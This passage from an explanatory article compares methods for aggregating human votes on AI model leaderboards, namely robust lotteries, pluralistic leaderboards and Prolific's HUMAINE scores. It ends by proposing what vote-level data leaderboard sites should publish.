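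The held-out result suggests that at least some of the differences in which models voters prefer across languages are probably real. If the groups differed only by chance, spreading the picks over weaker models would tend to lower the win rate in every group. The paper also reports that, for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42–47% of the time. This figure is more striking but is weaker evidence, because those pairs are the most extreme of many and the calculation counts even a tiny difference as a reversal.

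Robust lotteries also protect against crowding. If a developer adds versions of a model that are no better than the original against any opponent, the other models' probabilities don't change.

The lottery needs more data than Bradley-Terry because it uses only each pair's own results, so it treats a pair with no votes as evenly matched. Its output is also less clear, because it gives a set of good models with probabilities and doesn't rank the hundreds of models outside the set. It works best for a company that can send different requests to different models, and is less useful to someone choosing one subscription.

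### Rankings that represent groups of users

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, still rank models, but they want the top places to include a good model for every large group of users, because they assume that a user will try the first few models and keep the best one.

Their standard comes from the theory of electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In one of their examples, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry ranks a, b and c highest. That list isn't stable, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f would make it stable.

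Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population in which each person's favourite is a, b or c, yet the vote shares for every pair of models are the same as in the first. Totals for each pair therefore can't distinguish the two populations. To tell them apart, the leaderboard needs data on how the same person votes on several pairs.

Their algorithm therefore asks each user for a number of comparisons that grows roughly in proportion to k. It picks a few models that suit many users, then finds the users those models don't suit and picks more models for them. Asking each user for that many comparisons is demanding. According to Scale AI, about 60% of participants on SEAL Showdown took part in three or fewer battles.

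The proven guarantee is also much looser than the standard. For a list of fixed size, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16 times 1/k, and the limit proven for a full ranking is at least four times higher. For a top ten, even the lower limit is about 160%, so it guarantees nothing.

The simulations are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models in a public release of Arena votes and created artificial users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. When users' preferences stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With more varied users, only the top five failed, and with very varied users, no Bradley-Terry list failed. The new rankings passed at every list length.

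Each of these users had one fixed ranking of the models, whatever they asked, but a real person may prefer one model for code and another for recipes. The algorithm also has to choose which pairs each user sees, so it can't run on votes that a site has already collected.

The guarantee protects large groups more than small ones. If the people who send refusal-prone prompts are 9% of users, even perfect local stability protects them only in lists of 12 or more models. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish between a group that wants frank medical advice and one that wants help with fraud.

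### Several scores from one conversation

HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research recruitment company Prolific, separates the qualities that voters judge instead of the prompts. Participants talk to two anonymous models for at least three turns on a subject from their own lives. They then choose an overall winner and compare the models on four further qualities:

- how well they did the task
- how smoothly they adapted to the conversation
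- how they communicated
- trust, ethics and safety

Prolific's *HUMAINE* reports 21,352 sets of judgements on 27 models from more than 20,000 people in the US and UK. The company recruited about 1,000 people for each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics, then reweighted the results to match census data. This applies the declared-mix option to people, for whom a census provides a firmer basis than anything available for prompts.

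The statistical model gives each AI model a baseline score for each quality, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. It shrinks adjustments that have little data behind them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 97% chance of being the best overall. The largest disagreements were between age groups, but they didn't change the top of the overall ranking much.

The safety score was the least informative because so many participants declared a tie. Prolific suggests that the leading models may be similarly safe, or that safety may not have come up in many conversations. The second explanation is plausible for people discussing work and hobbies. A separate safety question could still help with refusals, since a voter could prefer the model that answered and mark the one that refused as safer. But participants would need to bring prompts that some models refuse, and they would still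 be poor judges of harm to strangers.

Estimating results separately for each group takes many comparisons. Each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, or about 70 for each of the 22 groups. On their own, 70 comparisons would leave a margin of error of about ±80 Elo points, so the statistical model relies heavily on data from the other groups to estimate each group's results.

| Method | What readers get | Extra data it needs | What readers lose |
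| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ranking with a declared mix | One order | Category labels | A mix that suits everyone |
| Separate category scores | Several orders | Enough votes in each category | A single answer |
| Robust lottery | A set of models with probabilities | Results for each pair in each group | An order |
| Pluralistic leaderboard | One order that represents large groups | Many votes per user, on chosen pairs | The assurance that a higher place means a better model |
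| HUMAINE | Five scores, with results by group | Recruited participants with known backgrounds | Simplicity |

For a large public site, the best option is probably to publish one ranking, state the mix of prompt categories it uses, and show the scores for each category beside it. This requires no new votes, and readers who disagree with the mix can calculate their own ranking.

### What a leaderboard should publish

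Readers can do that only if the site publishes enough detail. The list below uses the figures for A and B.

1. **Category shares.** Refusal-prone prompts supply 9% of decisive votes. The site should also publish the labelling rules, their version, and the shares for each month.
2. **Scores with intervals, overall and by category.** A leads by 19 points overall (7 to 31) and by 35 on ordinary prompts (22 to 47). It trails by 147 on refusal-prone ones (104 to 190).
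3. **Exclusions.** For every filter, the site should state how many votes it removed and how the ranking looks without it. Excluding the refusal-prone prompts removes 300 votes and raises A's lead to 35 points.
4. **Break-even shares.** B overtakes A if refusal-prone prompts exceed 20% of votes (13% to 27%). With hundreds of models, publishing these for neighbours in the ranking would be enough.
5. **Vote-level data.** Each of the 3,300 votes should have its own row, so that others can repeat the test instead of relying on the site's summary.

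Each row should contain the two models, their positions on the screen, the result (including the type of tie), the date, the prompt's labels and the panel's refusal rate. It should also include coded identifiers for the voter and the conversation, so that outsiders can account for repeated votes. Recording whether either model refused would let them estimate the refusal penalty.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the same case for tests with fixed questions, arguing that total scores hide faulty questions and questions that measure the wrong thing. To show that sharing item-level data is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models in one common format.

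The strongest objection to releasing votes is that developers could train on them. Scale AI refuses to share the votes behind its ranking and withholds similar data from the previous 60 days. That makes the ranking harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ranking measures a second trait. Arena, by contrast, publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

A site can get most of both benefits by publishing its data without the prompts and answers. Outsiders need only the labels, models, votes and voters to test whether models keep their order across categories. Withholding the text would give developers little to train on and better protect users' privacy. To check that the labels are right, outsiders would also need the full text of a random sample, which the site could release after a delay.
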